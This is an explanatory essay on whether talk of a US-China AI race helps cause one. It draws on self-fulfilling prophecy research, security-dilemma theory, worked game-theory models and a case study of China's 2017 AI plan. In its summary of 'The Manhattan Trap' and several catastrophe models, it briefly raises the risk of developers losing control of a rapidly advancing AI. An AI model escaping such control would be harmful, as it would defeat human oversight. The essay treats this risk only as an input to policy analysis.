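# Self-fulfilling race narratives and the security dilemma in AI

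## What it would mean for talk of a race to cause one

A race narrative publicly describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between two states, nearly always the United States and China, that one will win and the other will lose. Critics think this narrative can help produce the contest it describes. They argue that when politicians and company heads in one country talk about a race, the other country's government sees a threat and responds. The response then looks like proof that the race was real all along, and cooperation becomes harder for both countries. The standard reply is that each government would compete just as hard without such talk, because each wants the economic and military power that AI brings.

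Whether talk of a race can cause one is a disputed question, and scholars debated versions of it long before AI. Sociologists argued over beliefs that make themselves true, and international relations scholars argued over states that frighten one another while trying to be safe.

### Beliefs that come true because people act on them

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained the idea with an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, three days before payday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it withdraw their money, and more depositors come to believe it when they see the growing queue. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by Thursday night the bank is insolvent.

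A self-fulfilling prophecy, then, is a belief that is false or undecided when people adopt it and becomes true because they act on it. What bothered Merton most was the aftermath, a "reign of error" in which whoever started the rumour can point to the ruined bank and say he was right. He also got to arms races very quickly. On the same page as the bank, he describes two nations whose leaders think war between them inevitable. Each counters the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own, the stockpiles grow, and in the end the expectation of war helps to create the war. ("Helps to create" is a more modest claim than the bank story makes, and probably the right one for states.)

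Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a chapter of the Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology, set out conditions for recognising a real case. Someone believes that another party has a certain quality and acts on that belief, and the action gives the other party that quality. A different belief must also have led to a different outcome. In one of his examples, police take an unruly crowd for a violent one and charge it, and the crowd fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand, so Biggs drops the requirement that the belief be false at the start. It is enough that the crowd would have gone home if the police had held back. This fits states fairly well, since a government's intentions are often unsettled when a rival forms a view of them.

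Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on, a condition people tend to forget. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but he doesn't count this case because they know that is the reason. Depositors in a bank run think the bank was already unsound, and assume their belief merely describes the facts. This mistake is easy to make because most beliefs of this kind do merely describe the facts, and the two situations look the same to the people in them. Banks do fail because they are insolvent, and enemies do attack because they are aggressive.

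Self-fulfilling prophecies happen less often than their fame suggests. Biggs reviewed research on real bank runs and found that runs did force sound banks to close temporarily. Economic historians could not distinguish the banks that closed and reopened in the panic of 1893 from those that never closed. But the banks that failed in the 1930s, including in the Chicago panic of 1932 where Merton set his example, had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Solvent banks mostly kept the confidence of their large depositors, who had better information. In school experiments, researchers gave teachers false beliefs about pupils, and high expectations raised IQ scores by at most about a third of a standard deviation. Other studies found that teachers' ordinary expectations were usually accurate. So beliefs can make themselves true, but the effect is often modest, and a bank's condition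 generally matters more than the rumour. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that talk of an AI race caused the race.

There are still reasons to take the possibility seriously for AI. Biggs argues that people act on such beliefs without waiting for evidence when one mistake would be much worse than the other. A depositor loses only an afternoon by panicking over a sound bank, but loses everything by trusting a failing one. In the race narrative, one side will win and the other will lose, so waiting to find out whether the rival is really racing looks similarly reckless.

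False beliefs also last longer when people gain from spreading them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts technology executives and investors in that role, including Marc Andreessen, who invoked Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. Such people may still believe what they say. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds a sincere conviction that AI is winner-take-all in the early writings of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

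A prophecy can also be self-negating if it warns people of something and they prevent it, as when a flood forecast leads a town to build a wall that keeps the water out. In *The Role Of Self-Fulfilling And Self-Negating Prophecies In International Relations*, David Houghton (2009) applied both ideas to scholars' own theories. He thinks the democratic peace (the theory that democracies do not fight each other) can come true because leaders act on it. In 2009 he classed the "clash of civilizations", a prediction of conflict between cultural blocs, as self-negating, though it could become self-fulfilling.

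Race talk can be both self-negating and self-fulfilling. Someone who says "China will win unless America speeds up" hopes to prevent the victory they predict. But the sentence also describes the two countries as racing, and that description may fulfil itself if America's speeding up convinces Beijing that it has to race.

### Why defence looks like attack

The security dilemma describes how a state can provoke a rival by buying things for its own protection. John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups have no higher authority over them, each worries about attack by the others and gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and no group ever has enough power to feel secure. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) became the standard treatment. In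 his terms, a security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, so that the other responds in kind.

The security dilemma hardly arises within a country, because people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Jervis contrasts this with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, even if Britain didn't intend to.

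Governments are bad at seeing this in their own case. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that the NATO treaty need not worry any nation that wasn't planning aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary. Anyone who believes that will take a Soviet objection as evidence that the Soviets are planning aggression. Jervis quotes the exchange to show how the dilemma gets worse when leaders, like the depositors, don't understand it. They assume that the other side knows their arms are defensive, so they read every response as proof of hostility.

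Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. He combined these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous world. Even peaceful states buy the arms an aggressor would buy, and in a crisis it pays to strike first. | The dilemma remains but is milder. Both sides can be fairly secure if neither asks for too much. |
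| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, though aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can show what they are, and others get warning of an attack. | The safest world. |

When offensive and defensive arms look different, a state can show that it is peaceful by what it buys, a hostile state reveals itself the same way, and a treaty can ban the weapons that are only good for attack. None of this is possible when they look alike. Jervis thought that people could often tell the two apart, and his best clue was mobility, because a fort can't move into a neighbour's territory. But he admitted that some cases were hard. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops.

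The security dilemma, as described so far, does not require anyone to say anything. Ships and missiles would be enough to drive it, which is a difficulty for people who blame the narrative. But Jervis's account does leave some room for talk to play a part.

Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. The worse that outcome looks, the sooner a state reacts and the less evidence it waits for. Supporters of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb made this argument: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." A story in which only one side can win makes restraint look worse to everyone who believes it, and a simple game can quantify how much difference that makes.

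Statements can also create the stakes of a race. Jervis wrote that if either superpower believed nuclear "superiority" mattered, it *would* matter in bargaining. He added that other countries based their view of whether it mattered largely on the American debate. He doubted that allies and neutral countries would have continued to judge the superpowers by their stockpiles if American spokesmen had kept insisting that extra warheads were a waste of money.

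The way a choice is framed can also hide one of the options. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, but omitted the case in which neither did. A government that describes its position as a race risks making the same omission.

### Two diagnoses with opposite treatments

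Suppose two states are arming and each blames the other. Jervis, in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, set two explanations side by side. The spiral model explains the hostility as mutual fear between security seekers, states that would restrain themselves if they trusted the rival to do the same. The deterrence model explains it as the real ambition of one side, an expansionist state that would press for advantage even if it felt perfectly secure. (The label is unlucky, because the model is one particular picture of the adversary and not the theory of deterrence as a whole.)

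The spiral and deterrence models describe opposite mistakes by governments. In a spiral, according to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, states punish others expecting compliance and get retaliation. Under the deterrence model, they make concessions expecting goodwill and get further demands. The models therefore imply that a government should reassure a frightened rival but stand firm against an ambitious one. The notes stress that where one policy would work, the other often makes things worse.

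Jervis is careful to say that the spiral model is not simply the wiser of the two models. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War how fear breeds conflict, so they were inclined to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted only security, but it helped bring about the devastation of Europe.

An observer often can't tell from behaviour which model fits. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that if conduct settled the matter, governments would know when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. He recommends that historians look in the archives, but even there the answer can change with how far back they trace a motive. Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West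 Berlin, an apparently offensive aim, but he wanted that pressure largely for the seemingly defensive purposes of propping up East Germany and keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

Both camps in the AI debate tend to overlook what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for security but cannot achieve it because of technology, shifts in relative power or their own high security requirements. Neither side is greedy, yet there is no missed opportunity, because the problem is not simple mistrust. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, likewise distinguishes spirals in which a state takes threatening measures "deliberately and wittingly" for its own safety. Such a state has not misunderstood anything, so its conduct falls outside Biggs's definition. Showing that the United States and China are both security seekers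 would therefore not show that talk had set them racing, since they might be racing because they fear each other's AI systems.

### Why AI is hard to read

AI sits in the upper row of the table, where offence and defence look alike. It is a hard case even for that row, partly because it is dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes it as already reshaping both military doctrine and the economics of industrial production. In older rivalries, commercial value offered a rough way to tell civilian projects from military ones. Jervis notes that a new transport link alarms the neighbours more when it has no commercial value, because then only an army could want it. That test is nearly useless for AI, since almost every large data centre has a commercial reason to exist.

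AI is also harder to count than battleships or missile silos. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and its abilities depend on training methods and uses that outsiders do not see. Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to count, which is one attraction of chip controls. These US export rules limit China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and computing power.

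The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* stresses that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of anyone else in developing AI, so much of what a rival government watches is what companies do. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments tend to exaggerate how centralised and coordinated their rivals are. They can therefore mistake a product launch for a move in a national plan, or an executive's essay for a statement of national aims. Palladium warns that if China takes talk of Western AI domination seriously, it might well try to pre-empt that domination.

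In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors judge traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. They suggest new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The separation is meant to make it easier to tell what a country's AI is for, which would move AI down a row in the table.

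For now, a government that can't learn much about a rival's intentions from its equipment will rely more on what the rival's leaders say. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to expect race talk to do more harm in AI than it did with battleships, but it is not yet evidence. A government that can't see inside its rival's laboratories might equally ignore the speeches and assume the worst from the start.

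### How the argument reached AI

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, wrote the classic statement for AI, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in November 2017, when the rivalry was much younger. They treated the race narrative as a danger separate from an actual race and assessed the risks of each, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at the conference on AI, ethics and society where they presented it.

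Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership. The first version of the argument that talk of a race could cause one therefore already included much of the reply to it.

An article summarised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race rather than falling behind, because that perception would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, made the more modest point that people were using "race" for many different competitions, including those over talent, markets and military uses. An anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge disputes that AI is a zero-sum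 contest, in which any gain for one side is a loss for the other, and warns that the framing is influential mainly for reasons other than its accuracy.

This literature conflates two claims. The first is that the race narrative makes AI development worse. Lawfare, for example, has published the argument that the narrative rewards speed over caution and turns every policy choice into a sprint. The second is that the narrative causes states to race. The Lawfare argument could be correct even if China and the United States would have raced without the narrative. Only the second claim describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it needs its own evidence.

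### A test with four links

For race talk to have caused racing in a particular case, four things have to be true:

1. Race talk shaped a policy, or became known to the rival.
2. The rival read the talk, or the policy, as a threat.
3. The rival changed its behaviour for that reason.
4. The rival would not have done so anyway.

The rival can be either country. American talk may have moved Beijing, and Chinese talk may have moved Washington.

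Even the first link is harder to establish than it looks, because people often adopt a belief to justify what they already want to do. Biggs raises this objection to Merton's main application, American racism. White Americans may have denied Black children a decent education because they thought them less intelligent, or they may have used that belief to excuse hatred and fear. Biggs tests this by imagining the belief changed and everything else left the same. If officials had stopped believing in an AI race, would they have dropped the policy, or would they have defended it on grounds of trade or military strength? If they would have kept the policy, the talk of a race did not cause it. The rival may still have heard the talk, but then the argument has to rest on how the rival responded to the words themselves.

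Evidence for the second link is usually the most plentiful, since officials, military writers and state media publish their reactions, though some of the alarm they express may be for show. Timing alone does not establish the third link, because a Chinese programme that follows an American speech by six months may have been in preparation for years. Establishing that link requires a reason given when the decision was made, or a visible change in plans.

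Most of the argument about AI is about the fourth link, and no one can test it by rerunning history without the speeches. Sometimes, though, a change in policy allows a comparison. White trade unionists of Merton's day said they kept Black workers out because Black workers broke strikes. Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had since let them in, so the exclusion had been producing the strikebreaking. The nearest equivalents for AI are a rival's plans from before the talk began, and moments when one side changed its tone or policy and the other had a chance to respond. The archives Jervis would want are closed, especially in Beijing, so most conclusions about this link will be only probable.

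Talk of a race can also affect the speed or scale of a project that would have happened anyway. A government may build something two years sooner, or at twice the size, because of what the rival government said.

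## How beliefs about a rival can tip two states into racing: a worked model

Imagine two states, A and B, each deciding how to develop powerful AI. Each can either race, which here means going as fast as possible and cutting back on safety work to do so, or restrain itself. Neither knows what the other will do. The table shows what a state gets in each case. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and the rough size of the gaps matter.

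| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint. Racing alone is slightly worse because, although it gives a state a lead over its rival, a rushed system is dangerous to its owner too. If both race, neither gets much of a lead and both face that danger. Holding back while the rival pulls ahead is worst.

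Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them could catch a rabbit alone. Both states do best if both show restraint, but restraint is the better choice for each only if it expects the same from the other. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stopped racing alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0.

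Let p be the probability B assigns to A restraining. If B restrains, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4p. If B races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint gives B the higher average only if 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. So if B thinks A is 60% likely to restrain, racing is its better choice, even if it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

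### What race talk does to trust

B doesn't know whether A is a security seeker or an expansionist state. Suppose B puts the chance that A is a security seeker at 0.75, and assume for now that security seekers restrain and expansionist states race. Since 0.75 is above 2/3, B restrains, expecting a payoff of 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing.

Then A's leaders start to speak of winning an AI race. B expects such talk from 90% of expansionist states, but also from 45% of security seekers, whose politicians have voters to please. Picture 400 states like A. Of the 300 security seekers, 135 talk this way, and so do 90 of the 100 expansionist states. That makes 225 talkers, of whom 135, or 60%, are security seekers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

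(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.3375 / 0.5625 = 0.6

B's trust is now below 2/3. It expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races.

Suppose A is in fact a security seeker, as B still thinks more likely than not. A sees B racing and races too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. A's leaders can now point to B's programme as proof that they were right about the race, and they are unlikely to count their own speeches among the race's causes. If they had never talked of winning, B's estimate of the probability that A is a security seeker would have risen to about 0.94 instead of falling, because so few expansionist states keep quiet.

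What A's leaders say changes B's choice only if B starts out between about 27% and 80% confident that A is a security seeker. Talk of winning is twice as common among expansionist states, so hearing it halves the odds that A is a security seeker. If B starts above 80%, its confidence stays above 2/3 even after such talk, and it keeps showing restraint. If B starts below about 27%, it races even if A's leaders never mention winning, because their silence can't raise its confidence to 2/3. People who blame the rival's conduct see the United States and China roughly as this last case.

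Even alarming rhetoric makes no difference if both types of state use it equally often. If 90% of security seekers and 90% of expansionist states promise to win the race, B learns nothing from the promise about which type it faces, so its estimate stays at 0.75 and it restrains.

B can infer from boasts about racing whether its rival is peaceful or expansionist only if one type is more likely to make them. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, a survey of game-theory models of conflict, start from the premise that every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. A state speaking only to its rival would therefore have good reason to sound peaceful, especially if it were expansionist. Leaders who boast about racing are presumably talking to someone else, such as voters or investors. If both types of government need those audiences equally, B should learn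 little from the boasts. But B acts on its own estimate of how often peaceful governments talk like this, and that estimate may be wrong. To show that American speeches changed minds in Beijing, one needs evidence of how Beijing interprets American politics, and the volume of speeches is a poor substitute for that evidence.

Knowing that a speaker wants a race gives a government only limited protection against his talk, according to Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. They add a third player to a game much like this one, a hawk in country A who can only make public statements and whose motives everyone knows. He knows which way A's leader leans, and he speaks up when that leader is wavering. B hears him, expects A to harden, and so hardens itself. A hardens because it expects this of B. Neither side can safely ignore the hawk on its own, though both would be better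 off without him. Baliga and Sjöström's real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped to spark the Second Intifada.

This tactic works only when aggression by one side prompts aggression by the other, as in a trust dilemma. If toughness makes the other side back down, the hawk can't provoke anyone. The tactic also requires the hawk to know his own government's leanings, which is plausible for a senior official but less so for a typical technology executive publishing an essay.

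So far the example has made restraint too easy. B's choice depends on whether A will restrain, and a security seeker restrains only if it trusts its rival. If more than one security seeker in nine would race out of fear, the chance that A restrains falls below 2/3, even though B still puts the chance that A is a security seeker at 0.75. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström extend this reasoning. The states closest to being aggressive turn aggressive because they fear the truly expansionist ones. Slightly more peaceful states then fear both groups and turn aggressive too, and the fear keeps spreading to more peaceful states. Unless some states would stay peaceful no matter what, every state ends up choosing aggression, even when very few wanted a conflict. A little extra suspicion can therefore have a large effect, but a race can also start without anyone saying anything.

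### What race talk does to the stakes

Talk can also change how valuable winning seems. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that America's adversaries might doubt: whether AI could give any country a decisive and lasting advantage over others, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. Only the third is about American intentions. Claiming in a speech that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the century can affect what adversaries believe about the other two.

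If both states come to believe that a lone racer gets 5 instead of the 3 in the table, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If A restrains, B now expects 5 from racing and 4 from restraining. If A races, B still expects 2 from racing and 0 from restraining. B therefore does better by racing whatever A does, and the same is true for A, even though both would do better if both restrained than if both raced. Trust no longer prevents a race, because even a state that is certain its rival will restrain expects to gain more by racing.

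Smaller changes in belief also matter, because they raise the amount of trust that restraint requires.

| What both states believe | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 67% |
| A lone racer gets 3.5 instead of 3 | 80% |
| A lone racer gets 5 instead of 3 | No amount is enough |
| A state that restrains alone gets −2 instead of 0 | 80% |

With its original trust of 75%, B would race in every row except the first, without having learned anything bad about A.

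The last row differs because making defeat look worse raises the trust required but never creates a prisoner's dilemma. Even if B lost 20 by restraining alone, it would still restrain if it were 96% sure that A would too. Making victory look better, however, can remove any room for agreement. People who talk about a winner-take-all race usually do both.

This effect works through the prize, so it doesn't matter whether peaceful and expansionist leaders talk the same way. But governments have to believe the talk, and they can consult their own analysts. The result is also a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the belief is exaggerated, or its truth is at least unsettled. If a lone racer really would get 5, the talk is accurate, and the two states would have been in a prisoner's dilemma anyway.

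### Which game AI resembles

The best-known argument that states face a trust dilemma is Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They grant two assumptions that they think anyone who wants to race must make: that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

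If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it is finished. Good security would increase this risk, because a rival that can't steal the research and keep pace has more reason to strike. A decisive advantage over every other military and AI system would probably also require very rapid progress, during which developers would have the most trouble keeping control of the AI. Whoever controlled the system inside the winning country would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else there, which conflicts with the project's aim of protecting democracy.

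Katzke and Futerman argue that, given these dangers, neither state would want to build superintelligence if it believed the other wouldn't. Their sample payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (The second number in each cell of their table has to be the row player's payoff, or the table contradicts their text.) A state then does better on average by restraining itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect.

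In another of their examples, the decision still depends heavily on beliefs about the rival. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cares only about survival, it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

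On the other side, at least by its title, is a report from RAND, an American research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first and gets the larger payoff. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, while a country that stays at the baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

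(0.5 − x) × (first country's payoff − second country's payoff) > shared cost

The left-hand side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating alone. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1, and in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is 3.

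Under their payoffs, the trust needed for restraint equals the gain divided by the shared cost. A gain of 2 and a cost of 3 give 2/3, as in the worked example. With the same gain, a cost of 20 gives 10%, close to the figure implied by Katzke and Futerman's table. Despite their titles, the two papers mostly agree about the logic but differ on the size of the shared danger. Katzke and Futerman derive an enormous danger from the case for racing, while the RAND report leaves its size open.

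The RAND model and *The Manhattan Trap* also define restraint differently. In the RAND model, a country that restrains still has an even chance of reaching AGI first, but it proceeds more slowly and safely. Restraint in *The Manhattan Trap* means that nobody builds superintelligence, which requires more of both sides.

Models that leave out the shared danger produce a prisoner's dilemma almost automatically. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that slows down for safety therefore loses security by definition, and both cut safety to the minimum. A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes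 things worse, but adding shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as victory is good. A commenter suggested that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value victory far more than the usual calculations allow.

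Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad it must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for a pause to make sense. Take two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and believe the winner takes everything. The formulas give three ranges:

- Below about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
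- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefits, the lower boundary falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Two governments that think catastrophe is as bad as victory is good will therefore race if they believe the winner takes everything, but could agree to pause if they believe the loser keeps a share. This suggests that the stakes effect does not come only from the payoffs invented for the model. The effect also works in reverse, because warnings about losing control make racing look worse to both sides.

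We can't tell from these papers which game the United States and China are in, because the answer depends on what each government believes about risks that nobody has measured. Avoiding a race also requires both governments to believe they are in a trust dilemma. If one thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever the other does, and the other's best reply is to race as well.

People who blame the rival's conduct could most easily challenge the assumption about the states' character. Katzke and Futerman assume that both states care most about survival, which is close to assuming that both are security seekers. In the RAND model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. This simplifies the mathematics, but it removes the uncertainty about the rival that race talk is supposed to exploit.

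### What the model leaves out

The worked example leaves out companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development and can always speed it up, though governments probably have less power to slow it down. Rivals may also assume that governments guide the pace. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If B sees A's companies this way, racing by those companies lowers B's trust in A even when A's government is sincere about restraint.

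A leader's fear of losing office can also make racing more likely. Baliga and Sjöström describe a political system in which a leader loses power only if he holds back while the rival is aggressive. If staying in office is worth 2 on the scale used here, a leader who restrains alone now loses 2, and the trust required rises from 67% to 80%. They find that such "limited democracies" behave more aggressively than dictatorships or full democracies. In a full democracy, the typical voter also punishes a leader who attacks a peaceful rival.

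Restraint is harder with more players. Suppose B has two rivals, each 75% likely to restrain, and would fall behind if either raced. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that both restrain is only 56%, so B should race, even though it would have restrained against either one alone. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional states to narrow the conditions under which a pause is possible. Their model also covers unequal rivals, which the table does not. In one outcome, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and is far enough ahead to wait, while the lagging state races because it sees a chance to catch up.

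A's character is also fixed in the example, but Patell and Guest point out that governments change, and that a rival may expect a peaceful state to become aggressive once it has overwhelming power. B could be certain that A's present leaders are security seekers and still fear what comes after them.

Finally, states choose more than once, and repetition can change a game considerably. In the repeated game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both develop it safely, so a single round poses no dilemma. But the risk of disaster from unsafe development accumulates. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each, reduced in proportion to that risk. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, both would have done better to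 develop AI safely.

Repeated play can also support cooperation, because each side can punish the other later for racing now. But Abraham and colleagues note that the arrival of AGI ends the game. In their repeated version, restraint can survive even when the one-off gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost, provided that restraint yields more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. For example, if the gain exceeds the cost by 1 and restraint yields 0.1 more per round, restraint lasts only while the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 9%. A government that becomes convinced AGI is close therefore has less reason to hold back, even if its views of its rival and the prize stay the same.

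## China's 2017 AI plan and how each side read the other

Between 2016 and 2021, officials and analysts in Washington and Beijing studied each other's published AI plans for evidence of what the other government intended. The exchange is easier to follow than most because the main documents are public. It started with a Go match and some American reports on research policy.

### What Chinese planners took from AlphaGo and the White House

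In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, which originated in China. In May 2017, it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and the Chinese government blocked live coverage of the match. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on China's AI plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy.

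Chinese military strategists also held a workshop in April 2016 on what the Lee match meant for military command. Later that year a command centre of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, published an article concluding that AlphaGo's victory had demonstrated AI's "enormous potential" in combat command (quoted in Allen, 2019, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*). But AlphaGo was a company's product, and its effect in China didn't depend on any American politician talking about a race.

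On 12 October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports on AI, and a third followed in December. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), in *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, noted that the first two got little attention in the United States because of the presidential election. Searches for AI on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, jumped in October, though Ding notes that the year's biggest jump came after AlphaGo's victory.

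In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania compared China's plan with the White House reports. Both called for long-term research funding, cooperation between government and companies, more trained specialists, and work on AI's risks, and many details matched. Kania, who had helped translate the Chinese plan, went further in the New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, calling the American plans "seemingly the impetus" for China's.

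If so, Chinese planners were copying a useful template rather than answering a threat. Ding considers American inspiration a reasonable hypothesis but warns that it may reflect "mirror-imaging", the assumption that others interpret events as we would.

Chinese sources also point to domestic origins for the 2017 plan. Chinese agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in May 2016, five months before the first White House reports. The scientific side of the 2017 plan closely follows *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist who later headed the plan's advisory committee. Pan proposed five areas of research, all of which reappear in the plan. He mentioned AlphaGo and American companies' purchases of AI start-ups, but he argued mainly from China's needs in medicine, education, cities and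 the environment. He did not mention the White House reports, and he recommended international cooperation.

In July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat by AlphaGo, the Chinese government announced fifteen scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI. AI became the sixteenth in February 2017, four months after the first White House reports. The timing suggests the reports as a cause somewhat more than AlphaGo, but it fits a domestic explanation just as well, because the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed the addition and had been expanding its own work on related subjects.

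### What the plan contained

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The quoted phrases in this table come from *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017).

| Year | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Including related industries' separate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020** | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
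| **2025** | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| **2030** | "world-leading levels" in theory, technology and applications; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

These were ambitious targets. Ding used a market estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the 2020 target implied a tenfold increase in three years. He also corrected English reports that had described the targets as market size. The targets are for gross output, which includes sales between industries.

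Near the start of the plan, the State Council justified it by saying that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and were hurrying to issue plans of their own. It argued that China had to take the initiative too because its security situation was becoming more complex. This is close to a race narrative, although it doesn't claim that one country will win everything. It also shows Chinese planners using foreign planning documents as evidence of what other countries intended.

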